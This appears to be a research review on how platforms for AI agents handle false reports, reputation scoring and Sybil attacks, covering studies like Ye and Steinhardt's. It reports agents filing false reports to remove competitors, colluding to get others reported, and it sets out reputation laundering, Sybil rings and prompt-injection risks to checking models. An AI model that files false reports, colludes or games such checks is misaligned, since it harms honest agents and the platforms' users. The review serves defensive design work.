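An agent can lose customers over a bad rating or readers over a downvote, but a false report can get it removed from the platform. People already use such reports against each other. Gleicher (2021) announced in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that Meta had removed a network in Vietnam for mass reporting. Its members had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints to get government critics suspended, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*.

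In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested whether AI agents would file false reports against their competitors, and which ways of handling reports would stop them.

### Three settings, half the agents bad

The agents competed for 15 rounds in one of three simulated settings. In the marketing setting, each agent wrote one post per round to promote a product, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite post. In the chatbot setting, the two agents in each pair answered the same request, and five simulated users picked the better answer. In the fishery, up to 20 agents shared a lake of 3,000 fish, and each could catch up to 100 per round. The rules came from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries.

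Any agent could report any other and give a reason. An agent out of the game earned nothing more, which left more votes, wins or fish for the rest.

Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad, and all ran on versions of the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. The first was fine-tuning, or further training, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which concerned marketing, chatbots or fish. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The good agents had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code, so extra training alone can't explain the differences between good and bad agents.

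The second way was a prompt, which came in three versions. The mildest told agents to win at all costs, another hinted that they could use the enforcement system to get rid of competitors, and the most explicit told them to do so with false reports. Good agents in these runs were given a friendly prompt asking them to report violations they saw.

GPT-5 mini judged which agents had actually broken the rules. It read each agent's last three rounds, including the agent's written reasoning, and flagged only clear violations. When Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, the two agreed on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and GPT-5 mini missed violations more often than it flagged false ones.

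Ye and Steinhardt therefore call their violation rates conservative. But missed violations raise the count of false reports, because an accurate report counts as false if the judge missed the violation. Among agents that GPT-5 mini cleared, GPT-5.4 found violations by 13 per cent in marketing, 28 per cent in the chatbot setting and 37 per cent in the fishery, so some of the reports counted as false were probably true.

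### When every report removes its target

In the first test, a single report was enough to remove an agent. When the test included fine-tuned bad agents, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot settings. The bad agents broke the rules more often, as expected, but they also filed many false reports. One wrote in its reasoning that it would report a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Its fine-tuning data had not mentioned reports.

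The result held when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B. Doubling the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports. Increasing the number of competitors from 16 to 64 made no significant difference.

In the fishery, the same kind of fine-tuned agent reported mostly real violators. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, whereas a fisher loses most to agents that overfish. Under the simulation's growth formula, the lake can replace at most 225 fish per round. An agent that takes 100 uses nearly half of that, so reporting it protects everyone's catch, including the reporter's.

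This suggests that the fine-tuned agents reported falsely or truthfully depending on which benefited them. By contrast, even prompted agents told only to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery, and under the one-report rule they removed most of the population within three rounds.

Another possible explanation is that overfishing is easier to see. Every fisher saw every other agent's catch, while marketing agents saw only the top 4 to 16 posts and chatbot agents saw only their last opponent's answer. An agent that wanted to report someone could therefore find a real offender more easily in the fishery. Ye and Steinhardt did not run a version with hidden catches, which could have separated the two explanations. A higher share of offenders doesn't seem to account for the difference, since GPT-5 mini flagged about 55 per cent of the agents in the comparison sample in both the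 fishery and the chatbot setting.

### Checking reports and punishing reporters

The obvious fix is to check each report before acting on it. In the Checked version, a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the reporter's reason and the target's actions from the last three rounds. The platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. Ye and Steinhardt chose a small model because a large one would be too expensive to run on every report.

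Checked has no penalty for false reports, so an attacker can keep trying until the model makes a mistake. If the model confirms 5 per cent of false reports and its errors are independent, an innocent agent that faces 20 false reports has a 64 per cent chance of being removed. The platform also pays for all 20 checks.

With Backfire, the platform also removes any agent whose report the small model rejects. This stops repeated false reports, but an honest agent receives the same punishment as an attacker if it makes one mistake or if the model wrongly rejects its accurate report.

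RepVote instead gives each agent a reputation as a reporter:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the model confirmed, and f is the number it rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. One confirmed report raises this to 0.75, and one rejected report lowers it to 0.5. Facebook began a similar practice in 2018, scoring users' trustworthiness from zero to one after some had falsely reported items as untrue, according to the South China Morning Post's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*.

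When an agent files a report, RepVote adds the agent's reputation to a running total for the target. Once the total reaches 2/3, the model checks the target, the reporters' reputations change according to the result, and the total resets to zero. A new agent's report is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a reputation of 0.5 needs a second report to trigger one. Extra accusers made the charge seem more credible in the smear on Microsoft's platform, but under RepVote they can only make a check happen sooner.

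### Reputation laundering

An attacker can exploit RepVote by mixing accurate reports with false ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. If half the attacker's reports are false, its reputation settles at 0.5. The accurate reports may not disadvantage it, since they also remove competitors.

An asymmetric penalty makes laundering harder by giving a false report k times the weight of a valid one:

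reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × f)

With k at 3, an agent whose reports are half true and half false earns one unit of credit for every three units of penalty. As reports accumulate, the starting values matter less and the agent's reputation approaches 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. It stays near that level however many more false reports the agent files, as long as it files equally many true ones.

EscRepVote removes this floor by making each false report more expensive than the last. The first has a weight of 3, the second 6 and the third 9, which gives

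reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The penalty now grows with the square of the number of false reports, while the credit grows in proportion to the number of valid ones. The table shows the reputation of an agent whose reports are half false and half valid.

| Reports filed | Equal weights | False reports count three times | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
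| 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

A more careful attacker would file just enough valid reports to keep its reputation at 2/3, where each report still triggers a check by itself. Out of 300 reports, 100 could be false with equal weights, 42 with the threefold penalty and 9 with the escalating one. These limits hold for any order of reports, even if the attacker files all its valid reports first. They apply to one account, though, and assume the model judges every report correctly.

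### Wrongful removals and checking costs

Ye and Steinhardt measured what share of rule-breakers and what share of compliant agents each of the five methods removed over the 15 rounds. When their best method and the one-report rule removed the same share of rule-breakers, the best method wrongly removed half as many compliant agents.

Each full run has a single score, on which random removal would get 1. A score of 2 means that, averaged over the run, a method removed about twice the share of rule-breakers that random removal would have, with the same share of compliant agents removed. The last column of the table gives the amount of text the checking model processed under EscRepVote, relative to Checked.

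| Setting and type of bad agent | One report removes | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote | EscRepVote checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 | 0.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 0.96 |
| Marketing, abuse hinted | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 0.70 |
| Marketing, abuse explicit | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
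| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 | 0.63 |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 | 0.96 |
| Chatbot, abuse hinted | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 | 0.93 |
| Chatbot, abuse explicit | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 | 0.75 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 | 1.06 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 | 1.40 |
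| Fishery, abuse hinted | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| Fishery, abuse explicit | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 | 0.69 |

No method came first in every case. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 cases and never scored below 1.77, so it is the safest choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect. It needed less checking than Checked in eight cases. In the other four it needed up to 71 per cent more, perhaps because more agents stayed in the game and kept filing reports.

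Backfire did best when the prompt encouraged false reports, because attackers that file many of them soon get themselves removed. With fine-tuned agents in the chatbot setting, it did worse than random removal. The scoring also puts Backfire at a disadvantage in the marketing setting. The marketing rules cover only the content of advertisements, so an agent that wrote honest posts but filed false reports could count as compliant, and removing it could count as an error.

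Small differences in the table mean little because each score is an average of only eight runs. When Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote four times with the same settings, the score for fine-tuned marketing agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76. They also tried penalty weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7. A weight of 3 was best in six of nine cases and a weight of 1 in none, but the scores rose and fell without a clear pattern. They report no simulation of the threefold penalty without escalation, so the evidence for escalation itself is mainly mathematical.

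### An attacker that knows the rules

The simulated agents knew that a report might get its target banned. They saw who had been banned each round, but not who had reported whom or which reports the model had confirmed, so they had little chance to learn how the reputation formula worked or plan around it. An attacker on a real platform could read the published rules or work them out by trial and error.

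The checking model is an obvious target because its prompt includes the reporter's own explanation. An attacker could use that explanation to give a persuasive false reason or hide an instruction. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not test attacks on the model. Reputations also depend entirely on the model's verdicts, so an attacker that fooled it would gain credit for every false report, while honest agents would lose credit whenever the model rejected an accurate one.

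A group of attackers could also divide the false reports among themselves. Each new account starts at 2/3, so ten accounts can trigger ten checks with one false report each. In the simulations, some bad agents sent private messages asking others to report a third party, though this was rare.

Escalating penalties also give an agent a strong reason to abandon a damaged account and register a new one. One rejected report takes a new agent from 0.67 to 0.33, and registering again returns it to 0.67. Halpern, Kash and Logan raise the same problem with fines, which may be impossible to collect if agents can leave and return under another identity. Removed agents could not return in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

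### Honest agents that make mistakes

Under EscRepVote, the reputation of any agent that keeps making mistakes eventually approaches zero, even if the mistakes are honest and rare. After 100 reports, an agent that is right nine times out of ten has a reputation of 0.89 with equal weights and 0.75 with the threefold penalty, but only 0.36 with the escalating one. An agent with 90 accurate reports would then count for about half as much as an agent with no history. The effect is smaller over 15 rounds, but on a platform that ran for months, the most active honest reporters could lose most of their influence. Letting old mistakes expire would help them, but it would also help attackers that are willing to wait.

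EscRepVote at least doesn't remove an agent for a false report. Similarly, Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. Ye and Steinhardt suggest testing temporary suspensions and reduced visibility as alternatives to permanent removal. These would do less harm to an agent punished by mistake, but would also deter rule-breaking less.

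Penalties for false reports can discourage true ones too. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated market in which 18 agents traded goods and could cheat by taking a delivery without paying. In one version, a victim could file a complaint for a fee of 1 point. If an adjudicator upheld it, the cheat paid 5 points and the victim received 3. If not, the complainant paid a further 2. The complainant therefore gained 2 points or lost 3 overall, so filing was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 60 per cent.

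The adjudicator could check a public record of trades, so a genuine victim should have had a much better chance than that. Even so, Ng and Shen report that the fee and the risk of a fine deterred agents from filing complaints, and that cheats rarely faced one. Honest agents earned an average of 852 points over 200 rounds, compared with 1,209 in a market with no enforcement. The researchers ran each version only once, and the gap was already present in the first 50 rounds, before they added any dedicated cheats. Chance or some other feature of the complaint system may therefore explain part of the gap.

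The agents did better with a mediator that carried out both sides of a trade at once, earning 1,556 points. Cheating was impossible when both traders used it, so the agents had less need to complain. A platform that controls the transaction can prevent misconduct this way, but no escrow can guarantee that an advertisement is truthful.

### When the judge is dishonest

All of Ye and Steinhardt's methods assume that whoever runs the platform applies the rules fairly. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested what happens when the operator does not. They placed ten agents running on xAI's Grok in a simulated town, where the agents could work, vote, steal from or intimidate one another, and report crimes. The agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform, kept the only record of events and judged every report.

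In five runs, the host cheated. A script made the host's agents file 55 false reports against innocent agents from the other organisations. The host upheld all 55, and each led to a penalty. It also deleted its own agents' crimes from the record and upheld none of the 42 complaints about those agents.

In another five runs, each organisation kept its own copy of a record in which agents signed every action, and a report succeeded only if the organisations other than the accused agent's found the crime in their copies. None of the 55 false reports succeeded. This followed from the design, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues treated it as a check that the simulation worked. They also developed the record-keeping system and did not let the agents attack it. Such a record can prove that an agent took a forbidden action, but not that a permitted message was misleading, so it would settle few disputes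 under the marketing rules.

Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed expelling an agent from the host's organisation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected the victims to give up on a host that never upheld their complaints.

Accurate reports put the reporters at risk. An earlier experiment used an honest judge, and the platform punished crimes afterward instead of blocking them. Agents in that experiment committed 32 crimes against those who had reported them. One agent had instructions in its profile to create conflict, and it received 54 of the 57 penalties. After a penalty, agents typically committed their next crime within about an hour of simulated time.

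## Weighting votes and limiting the power of fake accounts

RepVote gives more influence to agents whose earlier reports were accurate. A platform can weight votes and ratings the same way, so that a hundred new accounts count for less than a few established ones. This works only if attackers can't manufacture a good record.

### The Beta score

The Beta score estimates how reliable an account is from its past outcomes, such as satisfied and dissatisfied clients:

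score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A new account starts with a Beta score of 0.5. One good outcome raises the score to 0.67, while 98 good outcomes out of 100 give 0.97. A plain average would rank the account with one good outcome first, at 100 per cent against 98 per cent. RepVote's basic formula is a Beta score with a higher starting value.

The added numbers correct for having few ratings but do little to counter fake ones. Suppose 2 of an agent's 10 real clients were satisfied, which gives a plain average of 20 per cent and a Beta score of 25 per cent. If the owner adds 40 good ratings from Sybil accounts, the average rises to 84 per cent and the Beta score to 83 per cent.

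### EigenTrust and a trusted starting set

EigenTrust, a method from 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives a rating more weight if other accounts trust the rater. Each account divides its trust among the accounts it has dealt with successfully. The system then passes trust along these links, round after round, until the scores settle:

new trust = (1 − ε) × trust received from other accounts + ε × starting share

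In every round, a fraction ε of all trust returns to a starting set of accounts. The platform can include every account in this set or only a few that it already trusts.

Take a network with two honest accounts, A and B, and an attacker, X. A gives all its trust to B. B gives 90 per cent to A and, by mistake, 10 per cent to X. If X has only one account, it gives its trust to A. If it has more, they trust only each other. With ε at 0.2, the attacker ends up with the following share of all trust:

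| Attacker's accounts | Every account in the starting set | Only A in the starting set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 58% | 15% |
| 10 | 86% | 15% |
| 100 | 98% | 15% |

If every account receives starting trust, an attacker gains more trust with each fake account. Giving starting trust only to A prevents this, because trust can then reach the attacker only through B's mistake, and a hundred fake accounts would gain the attacker no more trust in total than two would.

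The second account still raises X's own score from 3.4 to 8.4 per cent, because trust that enters the ring circulates there instead of returning to A and B. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) treats EigenTrust with a trusted starting set as Sybil-proof, while *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) lists it as limited by the starting set but not Sybil-proof. The example supports Prost's classification.

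### Why the score has to depend on who is asking

A symmetric reputation function uses only the pattern of ratings. It ignores which account is asking and which accounts the platform trusts, so renaming the accounts would not change the scores. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no such function is Sybil-proof, meaning that for every symmetric function there is some case where an attacker benefits from creating extra accounts.

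An attacker could copy the entire network, creating a fake account for every real one and a fake rating for every real rating. Because the copy has the same structure as the original, a symmetric function must give both the same scores. One of the attacker's accounts then ties with the best honest one. A symmetric function can avoid this only by giving everyone the same score, which would make it useless.

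An asker can tell the two networks apart because it belongs to only one of them. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores based on paths or flows from the asker are Sybil-proof. Traupman describes one such method, based on maximum flow, in which each account limits how much it trusts each account it knows. The asker's trust in a stranger is the most that can flow from the asker to the stranger through these links without exceeding any limit.

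Zhang and colleagues, who designed the payment system AgentValve, give an example in which two links with limits of 10 units each lead from honest accounts to an attacker's. The attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to each other with limits of 1,000, but no more than 20 units can reach them from the honest side unless an honest account extends more trust.

A defense against one kind of Sybil attack may not stop others. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for one another.

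As with RepVote, an agent with a bad record can improve its score by registering again. Friedman and Resnick showed in 2001 that when new identities are free, members have to distrust newcomers, which harms everyone who is honest. If the Beta score started newcomers at 0.1 instead of 0.5, few agents would gain from a new name, but every honest newcomer would score lower than an agent that had failed most of its clients.

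### Weighted votes on a shared knowledge base

Johnson's protocol, from June 2026, is for a knowledge base that agents write and check themselves. A new entry is accepted if nobody objects within a few hours. If an agent objects, others can discuss the entry and then vote on it, without seeing each other's votes until voting closes. Each vote has a weight of

weight = γ × Beta score + (1 − γ) × EigenTrust score

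where γ sets the balance between the two. A floor and a cap limit the result. The platform adds the weights of votes in favour and subtracts those against. In Johnson's simulation, a total of 0.6 or more accepts the entry and −0.3 or less rejects it. If two agents with weights of 0.8 and 0.7 vote in favour and three with weights of 0.2 vote against, the total is 0.9 and the minority wins. The full protocol sends unclear results to an arbitrator. Agents that break rules face graduated sanctions, from a warning through slower posting and suspension to a ban.

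The protocol allows for dishonest voters, including some that build trust before exploiting it, but it requires honest agents to hold most of the voting weight. Johnson tested it with 100 simulated agents. A moderate scenario had 40 honest and 10 malicious agents, and a harsher one had 25 honest and 20 malicious. The remaining agents in each included some that approved everything, malfunctioned, or copied the voter with the highest reputation. Each scenario ran 30 times with 1,000 entries, half of them good. The table shows the share of accepted entries that were good.

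| Method | Moderate scenario | Harsher scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Without discussion | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| Without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| With votes visible | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| One curator decides | 69.0% | 62.1% |

The full protocol lost 1.9 percentage points of accuracy in the harsher scenario, compared with 5.1 for a majority vote. Most of that difference came from the reputation weights, but hiding the votes improved accuracy more than the weights did in both scenarios. When votes were visible, the weighted system did worse than a majority vote because some agents copied whoever had the highest reputation.

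Johnson programmed those agents to copy, and none of the 100 agents was a language model, so the size of the effect depends on how many copiers the simulation included. Discussion was only a setting that made participants more accurate, and it had no significant effect on the results. No agent broke enough rules to trigger a sanction.

Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, and compared the results with X's own decisions. For notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol matched X's decisions 99.5 per cent of the time, and a majority vote matched them 98.0 per cent of the time. For notes with more than 200 ratings, the majority vote matched more often, at 98.2 per cent against 95.0 for the protocol. Weighting seems most useful when few people have voted.

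A large enough group of fake accounts could still win. If the minimum weight were 0.01, a thousand new accounts would have as much weight as ten agents with a weight of 1. The protocol bars newcomers from reviewing until they have some history, but a patient attacker can have its accounts build that history through routine work. Johnson concludes that a platform also needs limits on registration and a cost for each operator.

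### Limiting what a buyer can lose

AgentValve, from October 2026, applies maximum flow to payments. It builds on Bazaar, in which Post, Shah and Mislove calculated reputations in online marketplaces from the network of past successful sales. Each link in AgentValve has a capacity in money. A buyer can pay a seller only if the chains of links between them have enough free capacity to cover the price.

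The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the service. After a good report, it frees the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the price of the job. After a neutral report, it only frees the capacity, and after a bad one, it destroys the capacity. If the buyer doesn't report by the deadline, the system treats this as a neutral report.

Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can create unlimited accounts that praise one another, but can't corrupt the blockchain or a small set of trusted accounts chosen at the start. At any moment, honest buyers can lose at most the total capacity of the links from honest accounts to the attacker's. A new seller can buy its first link from a trusted account for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. A fraudster that pays $10 to enter can therefore put at most $10 of buyers' money at risk through that link.

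The test used a network of 1,055 accounts built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. Adding up to 10,000 Sybil accounts didn't change the possible loss. Under two simpler rules, which let payments grow with the number of good ratings or the value of reported sales, the possible loss grew 10,000-fold. This result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

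The share of honest payments that AgentValve refuses is a better measure of its practical value. Of 100 sample payments on the Ethereum network, 44 were impossible because the links could not carry enough money by any route. 50 went through when each payment could use up to eight chains of up to ten links each. All 100 succeeded on an artificial network of 8,192 accounts with six links each, so AgentValve needs a much denser web of trust than agents have now.

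A payment over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. That is expensive for small jobs. Xiong and colleagues traced payments to agents on Base, a cheaper blockchain, and found that most of those agents had earned less than a dollar in total.

An attacker can also pose as a buyer, paying honest sellers and giving them good reports to create links. It then makes more purchases through those links and falsely reports bad service, which destroys capacity between honest accounts. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage can't exceed the amount paid to honest sellers multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links in a chain. If chains are limited to ten links, paying $1 could destroy up to $9 of capacity. On the Ethereum network, the average damage peaked at 3.6 times the amount paid. The attacker's real cost could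 be lower, because the calculation ignores refunds.

The limit on losses applies only at a given moment, so losses can add up over time. If buyers notice a fraud only after the deadline, the system has already freed the capacity and the seller can cheat again. A malicious buyer can also reserve capacity, wait for the deadline and reserve it again, which blocks honest payments without any false reports.

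### Signals that expose one another

In November 2026, Prost proposed a different defence for MagMell, a network where researchers would publish and assess papers without a central operator. It exists only as a specification and simulations. MagMell would calculate several signals for each author and use the lowest as the author's score. The idea comes from combination drug therapies, in which a virus that resists one drug remains vulnerable to the others.

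The main signal is how much recognition an author's papers receive, mostly through citations. Other signals include the share of that recognition that comes from outside the author's field, the share of the author's papers that receive any recognition, how trusted the citing accounts are, and how rarely the author cites them back. Sybil accounts can supply citations, but few trusted accounts vouch for them. Established researchers who agree to cite each other are more trusted, but their citations are mutual and come from one field. An author who floods the network with generated papers may get a few citations, but most of the papers will have none.

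Suppose an account scores 50 on two signals, and an attack raises the first by 30 and lowers the second by 10. The average rises to 60, but the minimum falls to 40. If a second attack lowers the first signal by 10 and raises the second by 30, doing both raises each signal by 20, so the minimum rises to 70. A designer therefore has to choose signals that an attacker lacks the resources to raise together, even by combining attacks.

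Prost proves when an attacker's gain is limited in a simplified model where each attack has a fixed cost and a fixed effect on each signal. If some combination of attacks raises every signal by more than it costs, the model puts no limit on the attacker's gain. Otherwise, the net gain can't exceed the gap between the account's highest and lowest honest signals, so an account with honest signals of 40 and 70 could gain at most 30 points.

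The simulations assumed attackers that know the rules, run many accounts and collude. The table shows how many percentage points each attack moved the ranking of a newcomer with one strong paper. The geometric mean multiplies the signals and takes a root, so one very low signal lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

| Attack | Minimum | Average | Geometric mean | Recognition only |
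|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 citations from Sybil accounts | −61.8 | +34.3 | −19.0 | +33.3 |
| 100 citations from a citation ring | −61.7 | −11.8 | −42.7 | +37.5 |
| 5 generated papers | +3.1 | −10.4 | −21.9 | +3.0 |
| 50 generated papers | −61.4 | −2.3 | −33.1 | +18.2 |

The minimum punished large attacks severely but let a small flood of papers through. It also ranked honest authors less accurately, with a correlation of 0.51 to their true quality, compared with 0.62 for the average and 0.57 for the geometric mean. Since the geometric mean also made every tested attack unprofitable, Prost does not claim that the minimum is better. Attackers that combine several methods might change the comparison, but Prost has not yet simulated them.

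A large ring can make its behaviour look normal. Some of MagMell's checks flag the most unusual 2 per cent of accounts, so a ring that makes up 5 per cent of all authors mostly escapes them. In a separate simulation, such a ring ranked 34 points above honest authors of the same quality. When Prost added a fixed limit on mutual citations, the ring ranked 27 points below those authors.

The checks also penalise some honest accounts. About 5 per cent of honest accounts lost at least 10 points in the ranking and would need a human review. The figure was 9.5 per cent for honest accounts with unusual but legitimate habits, such as fast reading.

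The biggest unsolved problem is how to reward honest criticism. Reviewers in MagMell stake some of their reputation on each assessment and gain or lose it according to how independent readers later receive the paper. Between 81 and 98 per cent of honest criticisms never reached a result because hardly anyone read the papers. A criticised paper had an average of 1.4 independent readers when the assessment came due, compared with 79 for an endorsed one, so critics had little to gain from being right. Sending 15 per cent of all reading to criticised papers gave honest critics a net gain in reputation, but it lowered the correlation between rank and quality in that simulation from 0.85 to 0.73.

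### Shared errors, lost memory and hijacked accounts

Reputation systems for people assume that members make different mistakes, remember penalties and control their own accounts. Agents may do none of these.

Johnson's protocol raises a voter's Beta score when the voter agrees with the weighted majority. If five new agents running on the same model make the same mistake about ten entries, and a sixth, on another model, is right each time, the five reach a score of 0.92 and the sixth falls to 0.08. The most reliable agent then has almost no influence. The protocol penalises the five if a later dispute removes the entries, but the agents that judge the dispute may run on the same model as the five. Johnson encourages a variety of reviewers but does not require different models. AgentValve has a similar weakness, since buyers on one model could all approve the same poor service and increase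 the seller's capacity.

An agent without lasting memory can't learn from a penalty. Johnson's protocol therefore has the platform enforce penalties directly, such as by slowing the agent's posts or removing its right to vote, and notify the operator in serious cases. Penalties can deter the operator even if they can't deter the agent, provided that a new account costs more than repairing the old one. The protocol also quarantines agents whose errors look random, on the assumption that they are broken rather than hostile.

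A hijacked account keeps the reputation its owner earned, as Bob's did in the smear on Microsoft's platform. An agent with 90 good outcomes and none bad has a Beta score of 0.99. Ten bad outcomes after a hijacking lower it only to 0.89. Even if half the old evidence had faded beforehand, the score would still be 0.81. Hidden instructions in a single entry could also take over several trusted reviewers at once, and Johnson says the protocol can't prevent this.

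In AgentValve, a hijacked seller can take no more than the links to it allow, so the loss is limited but grows with the trust its owner had earned. A hijacked account in the trusted starting set would do more damage, because all three designs rely on such accounts to some extent.

Some of MagMell's signals would not work for agents. For example, it treats a review as suspicious if the reviewer had too little time to read the paper at human speed, about 238 words per minute, but an honest agent can read a paper in seconds.

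### What honest newcomers pay

Each of these designs makes participation harder for honest newcomers. Johnson gives them the lowest voting weight and keeps them away from reviews, AgentValve charges sellers a fee, and MagMell requires newcomers either to have an existing member or an institution vouch for them or to wait a long time. A member who vouches for a fake account can lose reputation.

MagMell places a new author at about the 27th percentile. Even so, 23 per cent of honest authors in the simulation would have ranked higher under a new name. Starting newcomers at the median would help them, but it would also give about half of all honest authors a reason to start again under a new name. An excellent newcomer reached the median in 14 weeks. One whose good work went unrecognised for a year took about 71 weeks, and an attacker with a stock of old accounts would not have to wait.

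To avoid this problem, Friedman and Resnick proposed giving each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace. An agent platform could issue one pseudonym per principal and have all of that principal's agents share the pseudonym's reputation. But someone would have to check who the principals are, which would bring back the central authority that open registries were meant to avoid.

Where a platform can't identify principals, the burden on newcomers should depend on how much damage they could do. A $10 entry fee makes sense for a seller that could steal $10, but it would exclude many honest agents from a forum where a bad vote does little harm. Hiding votes until everyone has voted, the measure that helped most in Johnson's simulation, places no burden on newcomers.

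## Changing what the feed shows and how fast claims spread

Hiding votes changes what agents see before they vote, but not how much influence each account has. A platform can also reorder the feed, require support from agents that usually disagree, slow the spread of a claim, or record its path. Developers can make agents more sceptical of their peers. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from simulations, which often use agents in place of people and include no attacker.

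### Hiding or delaying vote counts

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, measured how closely agents follow popularity. They simulated Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, with 558 agents running on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each agent saw 7 to 33 posts at a time, with their running totals of likes and shares, and could read, like, repost or quote them.

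The researchers scored each post's popularity on a logarithmic scale. With the shortest feed and no added instructions, a one-unit rise in the score multiplied the odds that an agent would engage with the post by about 100. With the longest feed, the figure was about 45, but it rose to nearly 3,000 when the prompt also told agents that reposting was the usual way to respond. A platform that writes part of its agents' instructions, as Moltbook does, could therefore strengthen herding without changing the counts.

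These figures don't show what hiding the counts would do. Agents saw the counts in every version, and a post may have had many likes simply because its content appealed to agents on that model.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, hid repost and follower counts in a simulated network of 500 users, all GPT-4o-mini agents with personas based on an American election survey. An agent's timeline held five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from other accounts. Hiding the counts lowered the highest repost total from 243 to 169 but hardly changed how unequally attention was distributed.

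One likely reason is that the timeline still favoured posts with many reposts, so popularity still determined what agents saw. Agents also accepted 81.5 per cent of opportunities to follow another account, up from 73.6 per cent, because some had been using follower counts to screen out minor accounts. On a network under attack, hiding the counts could remove a useful warning sign as well as a misleading signal.

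A platform could instead hide a post's total only until enough agents have voted. If each agent is right 60 per cent of the time and the total stays hidden until 31 have voted independently, then by the jury theorem the majority has about an 87 per cent chance of being right. Later agents that follow the majority are then more likely to be right than if everyone had copied the first vote.

The order of the feed must not reveal the hidden total. Sybil accounts could still supply all 31 votes. Such a threshold would suit only busy forums. On Moltbook, where more than half of posts had no upvotes, nearly every total would stay hidden permanently.

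### Changing the order of posts

Position in the feed can matter more than the counts. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 GPT-4o-mini agents a new feed of 40 real posts from X in each of 20 rounds. In the unmodified feed, agents engaged with 85 per cent of the posts in first place and 0.7 per cent of those in eleventh place or lower. The top three places accounted for 70 per cent of all likes, comments, reposts and follows.

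The researchers then added verified news posts. Two posts at random positions drew an average of 0.23 actions per agent per round, and four drew 0.36. Placing the two posts first and third raised their average from 0.23 to 1.62, about seven times as many actions. An attacker would therefore gain more by moving one post to the top than by doubling the number of posts.

The feeds in this experiment ran from newest to oldest, so chronological order still gives one post the advantage of the top position, and that post is whichever was published last. Votes no longer help an attacker, but frequent posting does. A waiting period per account is a weak defence, because with a 30-minute wait, someone with 30 accounts could still publish a new post every minute.

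It is uncertain how far the result extends to other agents. In the song experiment, most models showed little preference for the top of the list, but they had to pick exactly four short titles, whereas Li's team let agents respond to as many full posts as they liked. The top of the feed was also the start of a long prompt, and language models treat parts of a long text differently depending on their position. Li and colleagues did not separate this effect from the effect of feed rank, and they tested only one model, from 2024. Still, Hashemi and colleagues warn that even a weak preference for the top of a list sorted by popularity could make a group settle on whatever happened to lead early.

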